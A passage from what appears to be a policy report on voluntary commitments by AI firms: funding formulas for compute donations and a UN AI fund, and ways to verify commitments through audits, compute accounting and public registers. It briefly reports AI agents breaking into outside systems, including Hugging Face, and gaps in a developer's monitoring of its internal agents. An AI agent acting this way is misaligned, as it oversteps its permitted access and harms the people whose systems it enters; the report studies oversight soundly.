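That would be worth $175 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, $131 million at $1.50 and $263 million at $3. A commitment in chip-hours would protect the recipients from price rises, while one in dollars would buy them more computing if prices fell.

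The compute share yields more in this example only because its rate is ten times as high. One per cent of Company X's revenue would be $500 million, almost three times the value of 1% of its compute. Negotiators who argue about percentages before agreeing on the base could easily misunderstand each other.

The $175 million is also the price a customer would pay, and the donation may cost Company X far less. Hours that nobody would have rented cost it little more than the electricity to run them. If universities used only 60% of the hours, they would receive $105 million worth of computing, but Company X could still report the full $175 million.

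Counting chips but ignoring their speed creates another loophole. Suppose a firm has half a million H100s and half a million of Google's TPUv7s, each with about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100. If it gives away 10,000 H100s, it has given 1% of its chips but only 0.6% of its computing power. The commitment should therefore measure contributions in H100-equivalents.

### Profits above a very high level

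O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only an economic transformation could produce them. The clause works like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy:

| Part of the firm's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the firm donates |
|---|---|
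| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion), for a total of $488 billion. Because the highest rate is 50%, the firm always keeps at least half of any additional profit and never gains by earning less.

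World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is a profit of about $120 billion a year. Company X can't reach it because its revenue is only $50 billion. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, earn anywhere near that much, and even a company with a profit of $150 billion would owe only $300 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and strategic accounting, and the brackets create a loophole. If the firm in the example split into two companies with profits of $2.5 trillion each, neither would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe $45 billion instead of $488 billion. To prevent this, the clause would have to count the combined profits of all companies under common control and of any later spin-offs.

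Company directors in the United States must act in the company's interest, which might seem to rule out a donation this large. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because courts judge a decision by what the directors could know when they made it. They assume a 1% chance of windfall profits, discount future payments at 10% a year, and put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (Discounting at exactly 10% gives about $1 billion, but a very large company could afford that too.)

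The argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If its probability rose to 10%, the expected cost would be ten times as high, and shareholders would have better grounds to object. A windfall clause therefore needs an early signing deadline, even if no payment is due for decades.

The main drawback for less-resourced countries is the wait. A university in Malawi that needs computing time in 2028 can't use a promise that may pay out in 2060, or never. O'Keefe and colleagues also left open who would distribute the money. The clause is better used alongside a yearly contribution than in place of one.

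### The fund that the United Nations has proposed

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommended a global fund for AI that would take money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources. The body wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country a basic level of skills, data and computing, without promising everyone the advanced computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get.

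States then asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ways to pay for this. In response, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025) suggests an initial fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries move from the lowest of five levels of AI capacity to the next over two to four years. The United Nations classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. If the fund were divided equally among them, each would get $11 million to $33 million. At the $60,000 a chip that Cassava expects to spend, the higher figure would buy about 540 chips and leave nothing for staff.

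Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. The report suggests that technology companies voluntarily donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", but it doesn't define which transactions are relevant. If all of Company X's sales counted, it would donate $5 million to $25 million a year. Raising $1 billion in a year would require relevant transactions worth $2 trillion at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one.

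The report's model for the contribution is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. At that rate, about $130 million a year, a similar charge would need at least seven years to raise $1 billion. The comparison also makes a voluntary contribution look better than it should, because France, the charge's best-known supporter, collects it as a tax that passengers must pay.

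Vaccine bonds are a more useful model. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination, gets the money at once. According to the United Nations, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. AI firms could pay for a cluster the same way, but only if their pledges were binding, since investors would be unlikely to lend against a promise the firm could withdraw.

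The report also proposes matching gifts of computing credits or training with countries that ask for them. As the United Nations describes it, companies could sell their services at a reduced price and gain access to new markets and skilled workers in return. That may be a fair trade, but the discounted services shouldn't count towards a contribution at their full list price.

### What states have done since

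States have discussed the fund but not created it. The UN page that tracks the request, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it as completed. In December 2025, states finished a review of 20 years of UN work on the information society. The G77, a group of developing countries, wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, but the outcome mostly reaffirmed existing processes, as Global Partners Digital (2025) reports. States settled for a task force to study financing gaps. It is due to report in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

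In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, the top of the range. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment* records his argument that this is less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. That is true of Amazon or Alphabet, whose revenues are well above $300 billion, but $3 billion would have been a tenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue that spring, which was $30 billion.

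In July the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said the fund would not be set up before the session that began in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). South Centre called for the fund that month. On 23 November Guterres still described the fund as something he had proposed (WAM, 2026, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*). A related network of training and research centres has made more progress and now has 27 members in five regions.

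Some states prefer to run their own programmes. The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa in November 2025. A year later, an official said that a little over 10% was being deployed (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries*, 2026). The official's office finances Emirati exporters, sometimes through loans to governments that buy their products. African countries may get useful projects from this, but a shared fund would let them choose the supplier.

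### Lessons from climate finance and vaccines

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so developed countries met the target two years late.

The pledge had a total and a date but no agreed share for each country. When the money fell short, every country could say others should have paid more, and nobody could prove it wrong. The countries also hadn't defined what counted. Loans made up about two-thirds of the public money in 2022, and the OECD counts them at face value although the recipients have to repay them. An AI pledge of "$3 billion from industry by 2030" would have both problems. Still, the date and total gave campaigners a figure to measure progress against every year, and the countries eventually provided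 the money.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, sets the contribution as a share of each manufacturer's production. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests available to the World Health Organization (WHO). They are to donate at least half of this, or 10% of production, and sell the rest at affordable prices. Each manufacturer's duty would come from a contract with the WHO. The agreement left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which was due at the Assembly of May 2026. It cannot open for signature until states adopt the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

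This design would suit AI partly because the share is taken from goods as they are produced, so poorer countries don't have to wait until rich customers have enough. An AI firm would contribute a share of this year's chips instead of those it is about to retire.

The second is the exchange, in which manufacturers get access to samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and the countries that share them get a claim on the products. AI firms also need data from other countries. South Centre wants developing countries to control how others mine their national data and to benefit fairly from its use. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes sharing profits as compensation for the human work behind the training data. A country could, for instance, license health records or recorded speech for a fixed number of chip-hours. It can bargain only with data that firms don't yet have, since they have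 already collected most of the public web.

### Dividing a billion dollars a year

AI firms could avoid the climate problem by agreeing on a total and a formula together. Suppose the five developers in Epoch AI's table promised the full $3 billion over three years, and each paid in proportion to the computing power it was using in December 2025:

| Developer | Share of the five firms' compute | Payment each year |
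|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | $284 million |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | $258 million |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | $194 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | $163 million |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | $100 million |

Outside estimates are too rough to use for billing. Assuming the other four figures are right, Google's bill could be between $182 million and $359 million, based on Epoch AI's 90% range for the company's compute. The firms would have to supply audited figures, and somebody would have to update the shares every year.

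The choice of base also greatly affects how the contribution is divided among firms. If it were based on total revenue, Meta would pay far more than Anthropic because of its advertising business, but it would probably pay much less if only revenue from selling AI models counted. Charging the firms that use chips, as in the table, leaves out Oracle and CoreWeave. Charging the owners would shift most of OpenAI's charge to the companies it rents chips from, which would try to recover it through higher rental prices. Either approach can work, as long as the formula doesn't charge for the same chip twice.

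If the total is fixed, recipients know how much they will get, but the burden on firms becomes lighter as the industry grows. A fixed percentage would keep contributions in line with the industry's size, but recipients couldn't predict the amount. A reasonable compromise is to set a fixed minimum for three years and apply a percentage instead whenever it would yield more.

### Should firms have to pay?

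The practical case against a compulsory share is that no world body can impose one. The firms' home governments would have to agree, and most of the firms are American. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Both were talking about control, not a levy, but the United States would probably also reject a levy set at the United Nations.

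There are objections in principle too. A charge on revenue or chips falls even on firms that make no profit, and customers in poor countries might pay part of it through higher prices. If only some countries imposed it, developers elsewhere would gain an advantage. Elected governments can already tax these companies and spend the money on foreign aid, with more democratic control than there would be over a fund that firms help to run. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be preferable overall. They defend a voluntary clause because it needs only the consent of individual firms and can send money across borders, which most taxes don't do.

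The argument for making contributions compulsory is that voluntary ones will probably stay small. A firm that gives $200 million bears the whole cost, while its competitors share any benefit from a larger market. Less than 1% of AI investment goes towards social impact, according to a white paper by the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, described in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*. The white paper argues for more philanthropy, so its sponsors have an interest in a low figure, but even a figure several times higher would be modest. Companies invest billions in poorer countries where they expect a return. The least equipped countries offer little return, which is why the United Nations wants the fund to start with them.

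A conditional pledge could overcome part of this problem without a treaty. Each firm would sign a contract to pay its share, but the first payment would fall due only once the signatories held, say, 70% of the five firms' compute. No firm would then have to pay while most of its competitors did not. According to the table, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold 74%, which would be enough. If the signatories' share was still below the threshold on 31 December 2027, the pledge would lapse, and each signatory would have 30 days to announce what it would pay alone.

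## How could outsiders check that the commitments are kept?

If a firm has promised to publish something, anyone can look for it the day after the deadline. Promises about what happens inside the firm, such as testing a model before staff use it, are harder to check because outsiders need access to its records, computers or employees. The recipients are best placed to say whether a firm has kept its promises of support to poorer countries.

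The table lists seven methods, roughly in order of the access they need. The last is different because it checks governments.

| Method | What checkers can find | What they can miss | Who pays | How soon a missed date shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scorecards | Missing or vague documents | Anything the firm does not publish | Universities, nonprofits and their donors | Months, for a full scorecard |
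| Standard self-reports | Unanswered questions, changes from year to year | False or flattering answers | The firm, plus a small secretariat | At the next report, often a year later |
| External audits | Gaps between policy and practice | Whatever the contract leaves out | Usually the firm | Weeks or months |
| Inspection by regulators | False statements, records the firm would rather keep private | Areas the regulator has no staff to examine | Taxpayers | Days, though the public may never hear |
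| Compute accounts | Undeclared training, compute moved away from its promised use | Mislabelled work, and whether the work was any good | The firm | About two weeks |
| Staff reports | Hidden decisions, ignored test results | What staff don't know or dare not report | Staff, who risk their jobs | Hours, or never |
| Peer review between states | Governments that do not enforce or deliver | The conduct of single firms | Governments | Up to several years |

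### Scorecards and self-reports

Anyone can compile a scorecard without the firm's permission, but it takes time. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledge appeared about eight months after the study's cut-off date, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index has appeared about once a year. That is fast enough to judge a firm's habits but too slow to catch a missed deadline. A list of what each firm has committed to deliver, and whether it has done so, would work better for deadlines, and one person could keep it up to date.

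Scorecards also depend on what firms choose to report. *Unmitigated?* (2026) studied the world's 100 largest companies and found that 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks. They rarely said which risk a measure was for, so a reader can count the measures but can't judge whether they are enough.

A standard form at least gets every firm to answer the same questions. The main international one comes from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), in which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Its first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment and security to the labelling of AI-generated content. Reports had no page limit and could cover one model or the whole company.

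For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues studied the first 24 HAIP reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten covered both company policies and particular models, and one was mainly about models. Most answers were too general to verify and gave few figures such as error rates. This was partly because many questions on the form asked whether a firm did something, not how it did it.

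Most firms also failed to separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out, so a reader can't tell whether a deadline has been met. This is a serious fault in a form for checking dated commitments, but adding columns for "in place since" and "due by" would fix it. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report could still help a company notice gaps in its policies and settle who was responsible for what.

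Version 2.0, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, has a simpler structure and separate questions for firms that develop models, build applications or use them. *Unmitigated?* describes it as an improvement but points out that a firm can still complete the form without naming any risk it faces.

According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had by then pledged to fill in the new version. The OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September to be included in its next review. At the end of November, its public list had 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026. Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged had a 2026 report on the list. Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere did, but Amazon and Mistral AI did not. Those without one have not broken their pledges, because submissions stay open and the September date only decided who would be in the review. Anyone can make this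 comparison in ten minutes, which is a good argument for public lists with dates.

At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round filed again in 2026, a decent rate given that there is no penalty for not filing. Meta and xAI are not on the list for either round.

The OECD publishes the reports without checking them, so a firm could leave out a serious incident and its report would still look complete. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about the break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors, but the point doesn't depend on whether that remedy is a good one.

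### What an audit can establish

An audit can mean three weeks of querying a model or several years of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how far they can rely on an audit's findings. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could find | What could stay hidden |
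|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, compute records, past incidents, staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; skilled fraud |
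| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

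The level of audit needed depends on the commitment. At level 1, an auditor can confirm that a firm has the test report it promised. An auditor needs level 2 to confirm that customers are using the same model that the firm tested, level 3 to rule out major undeclared training runs, and level 4 to detect smaller hidden runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they gain if demand for audits grows. But sceptics can also use the levels to ask what an auditor was unable to see. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that governance frameworks rarely require evaluation reports to state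 what access the evaluators had, so the answer is often not public.

Outside investigators sometimes get much less than level 2. After an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. More access can achieve more. In October 2026, METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the company extended its coverage.

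Goyal and colleagues also trained neural networks to act as auditors, to test how much access helps. They varied each auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than greater access did. Access was decisive for catching a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of access to the internals helped most, and deeper access did not always help.

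The first two experiments used small, simulated models, so the exact trade-offs probably won't carry over to a frontier model. But the experiments do suggest how a firm and an auditor could bargain. When the question is about bias, a firm that wants to protect its model's internals could offer the auditor more queries instead. It shouldn't have that option when the auditor needs to know whether the answers are real.

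### Who pays the auditor, and who publishes the findings

The audited firm usually pays the auditor. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if one agency withheld the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. AI developers could shop for a lenient auditor in the same way.

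Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited firm would have to pay for the audit. The signatories of the White House accord could set up a similar arrangement much sooner by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors.

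Control over publication matters as much as money. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control by the company, and that OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. The article suggests that an independent security expert decide whether to withhold details that could help attackers, and that the public version give the reasons. An audit contract could also set deadlines, giving the firm 20 days to correct errors and requiring the auditor to publish within 60 days of finishing, even if the firm dislikes the wording.

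### Are there enough auditors?

There are many AI auditors, but few can assess a frontier developer. A British government study cited in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted 524 UK firms selling AI assurance services in 2024, 84 of them specialists. The leading developers are turning instead to a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report from October 2026, also reports that nobody has settled who should fund these groups.

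The methods are immature too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems, found that more than 66% were still concepts or proposals. Many had no clearly independent auditor and followed no fixed standard, so the review describes them as closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Firms can use a registry to find evaluators, but it doesn't show whether those evaluators do good work. To check the quality of their work, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an accreditation, like the American body that supervises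 accounting firms.

For the six firms due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, the main shortage is of qualified people. If each firm commissioned a level 2 audit, the total might be around $6 million, a trivial sum for companies of their size. Finding six teams that understand frontier models and have no financial tie to any developer will be harder. Money is a bigger problem for universities and small nonprofits. The EU's Code of Practice expects developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026), but evaluators would still need funding for salaries.

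### Inspection by regulators

A regulator with legal powers, such as the European Commission, can demand records that a firm would refuse to show an auditor, and can punish false answers. Inspection by such a regulator is therefore the best way to check promises that a firm has a strong reason to break secretly. Government testers without these powers depend on the firm's cooperation. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

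Inspection results are often confidential, so the public learns nothing from even a thorough inspection. Without revealing any secrets, a regulator could publish the date of the inspection, the commitment checked, and whether the firm had kept it.

### Accounts of compute use

Every large training run uses chips, so a full account of a firm's chip use would reveal whether the firm is doing what it promised. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, designed such an account to verify a slowdown in research that makes AI more capable. It has four steps:

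1. The firm logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and who started it. Where relevant, the log also records the model and the data.
2. It converts all the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI tools and staff then sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable ("capabilities") and those that don't. The firm also estimates how much compute was idle.
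3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and estimated error. It adds short descriptions of, say, 30 projects from the non-capabilities group, picked at random so that projects using more compute are more likely to appear.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19%, safeguards 4% and other research 4%. Another 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, so it counts towards capabilities.

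The random sample is useful because the easiest way to cheat is to label capabilities work as something else. If a firm mislabelled a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities group, the chance of at least one such project turning up in 30 draws would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

The auditor would still have to judge whether the project counted as capabilities work. The boundary is vague because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Dean and Larsen count work that does both as capabilities work.

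They consider the basic version too weak to withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large change, such as a cut in capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%. If the 6% refers to a firm's total compute, the error would be far too large to check a promise to donate 1%. The recipients' own records are better evidence of donated computing time.

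Many developers rent most of their chips, so an auditor can compare the chip use they report with their cloud suppliers' bills. If a developer reported 500 million chip-hours but its suppliers billed it for 600 million, it would need to explain the difference. Neither figure would show the quality of the safety research.

### Staff and other governments

Employees may be the only people who know that a manager ignored a test result or backdated a report. They can report it within hours, but at some risk to themselves. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, according to Formosa Deportiva's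 repost.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a clearer rule might have prevented the dispute. A firm could list in advance what its staff may tell the auditor without asking a manager, and promise not to punish them for sharing it. The auditor also needs a way to receive messages that the firm cannot read.

Governments can also check one another. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) points to precedents, including the World Trade Organization's reviews of trade policy and the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Under the nuclear convention, governments report on the safety of their own plants and question each other's reports, normally every three years. A similar review for AI could reveal that a country has an AI law but no inspectors, but it is too slow and too general to catch a firm that published its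 model report two months late.

### Checking support for less-resourced countries

Commitments to provide support need different evidence, because support can arrive on time without helping anyone. The World Trade Organization has long dealt with this problem. Article 66.2 of TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property, requires developed countries to give their firms and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. A 2003 decision requires the developed countries to report on these incentives every year, with a full report every third year and updates in between.

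The reports do not establish how much technology arrived. Suerie Moon reviewed the submissions from 1999 to 2007 and found that many of the programmes listed did not target the least developed countries or did not transfer technology. TRIPS doesn't define technology transfer, so governments have wide freedom to choose what to list, and no recipient has to confirm it. A yearly report from an AI firm on its "support for the Global South" would have the same weaknesses.

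A better record would cover the situation before the support, the delivery, the use, and what remains afterwards. Take Company X's promise of 500 chips for a group of public universities, with five years of support:

| Stage | What to measure | When | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Chip-hours the universities already use each year, and staff who can run a cluster | Before signing | The universities |
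| Delivery | Chips running, as opposed to ordered or shipped | 30 June 2028 | The universities, after a week of tests |
| Use | Chip-hours that local projects used, out of 4.38 million available a year | Every six months | The universities, from the system's logs |
| Lasting effect | Chips, or replacements, that local staff still keep running | 30 June 2035, two years after the support ends | An outside evaluator |

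The baseline prevents Company X from taking credit for engineers who were already there. The figures on use may matter most to the universities. If local projects used only 10% of the hours in the first year, Company X would still have met its deadline, but the universities would know that they needed engineers more than another 500 chips. Zeng and colleagues also want to judge capacity-building by whether people use, maintain and update the tools they receive.

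Even so, these figures don't prove that the support caused a change, because the universities might have found chips elsewhere. Comparing them with similar universities that received no support would help, but the result would never be conclusive with only a few universities.

Double counting is easier to prevent. Suppose Company X, a foundation and a development bank each pay $10 million towards one project. If each announces a "$30 million project", a reader who adds up the announcements gets $90 million. A public list could give the project a single reference number and record each funder's share, with separate columns for money promised and money paid. Training programmes should count people rather than certificates, because one person may earn three.

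Confirmation by the recipient can be unreliable, because a university that hopes for a second grant may sign for a delivery that was late or broken. Recipients should be able to report problems in confidence to whoever keeps the list. If a recipient doesn't answer, the entry should read "unconfirmed".

### Evaluation as a condition of funding

Outsiders rarely evaluate AI systems in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years, although Latin America's public sector alone had 234 known algorithms. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

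Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame this mainly on funding. Auditors appear where somebody requires an audit and pays for it, and no major funder of important AI systems in these regions does so. They therefore want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. Funders could start doing this without a new law or regulator, which makes it one of the more practical proposals for countries that have neither.

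A Latin American government used a system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. Auditors found that it largely detected poverty and often scored children whose data had not been used to train it. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it was never released. A funding condition should therefore also require that audit reports be published by a set date.

Eticas, the organisation behind the paper, carries out such audits and would gain from the rule. A full audit could also cost more than a small pilot project, and a funder that wants a success story may pick a lenient auditor. These are reasons to match the evaluation to the project's size and to let someone other than the funder choose the evaluator. The programme that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced for 1,000 African clinics would be a good place to try this. The foundation could hold back the last part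 of its funding until an evaluator had published results from, say, 50 clinics chosen at random.

### Who could keep a public register?

A public register would collect all of this in one place. Each entry would give the exact promise, the due date, the evidence, who checked it and how, and the result. Zeng and colleagues would also have each entry include the remaining risks and the date of the next review. If a firm changed its promise, the old wording should stay visible.

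| Possible host | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all member states | Meets for two days a year and does not check firms |
| OECD | Already runs a form and a public list | Does not verify reports; no Chinese, African or Latin American organisation is on the list |
| Government safety institutes | Can test models and handle secrets | Depend on their governments and often on the firms' consent |
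| A new independent body | Could choose its own staff and methods | Has no mandate, budget or guaranteed access |

The China-based World Internet Conference favours checks through the United Nations. Its proposal calls for regular public assessments of whether countries and international organisations keep their commitments, including those on development assistance. This would give poorer countries a voice that the OECD can't offer most of them. But the assessments would cover only states and international organisations, while firms would face separate audits and disclosure duties. The United States rejects global governance of AI, so it would probably not help a UN body examine American companies.

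Safety institutes are poorly placed to judge firms' support for poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that the institutes' mandates cover the dangers of frontier models but not systems already in use. The institutes could still confirm confidential details, such as whether a firm gave them a model 30 days before release.

The quickest option is probably a small independent body, perhaps at several universities in different regions. It would need nobody's permission to list firms' public promises and mark which ones have been kept. It could use the OECD's self-reporting form for firms and ask safety institutes to confirm what it can't see itself. It could also accept money from firms if no firm paid a large share of its funding or had any say over the entries.

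States could then discuss the results once a year at the Dialogue. The next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. All five deadlines under the White House accord will have passed by then, so a register started now would contain results to discuss.

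## What makes a firm keep a promise that no law enforces?

A firm is more likely to keep a voluntary promise if outsiders will notice when it breaks the promise and can penalize it for doing so. Much of the evidence comes from industries where outsiders neither noticed broken promises nor penalized firms for them.

### A thousand emissions targets

Corporate climate targets resemble AI commitments because the firm picks the goal and the date, then reports its own progress. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. Each target had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

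| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Stopped mentioning it | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

Some of the 320 companies in the last row had replaced their target with a more ambitious one, but others probably expected to miss theirs. Jiang and colleagues used emissions figures to check those of the 320 that had an absolute target, and found that 63% would have missed it. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times the 88 in the table.

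The companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed, and only 26 of those 78 admitted it. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings, the tone of press coverage or shareholder proposals, even though announcing one had improved press coverage and ratings, but not share prices.

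The three companies in the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three had admitted the failure themselves. Around the time of the headlines, Kraft Heinz's shares lost about 6% and FedEx's about 4% beyond what market movements would explain. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that publicity can hurt companies, and that it first hurts those that admit their failures. A public register of AI commitments should therefore record a failure whenever a firm reports no result within, say, 30 days after a deadline, so that firms gain nothing by hiding one.

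### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme to improve its members' environmental and safety record. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets, so a firm could have met the waste-reduction rule by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled a member for neglecting the codes. One of its board members said the programme relied on persuasion, with no threat of punishment.

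*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions that about 1,500 chemical firms reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members became cleaner, but probably not because of the programme.

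King and Lenox acknowledge limits to their study. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The data also did not cover accidents at work or firms' dealings with suppliers. And if the programme drew public attention to non-members, it may have caused some of their progress.

Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear power industry. The industry's institute inspected its members' plants and could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in its success.

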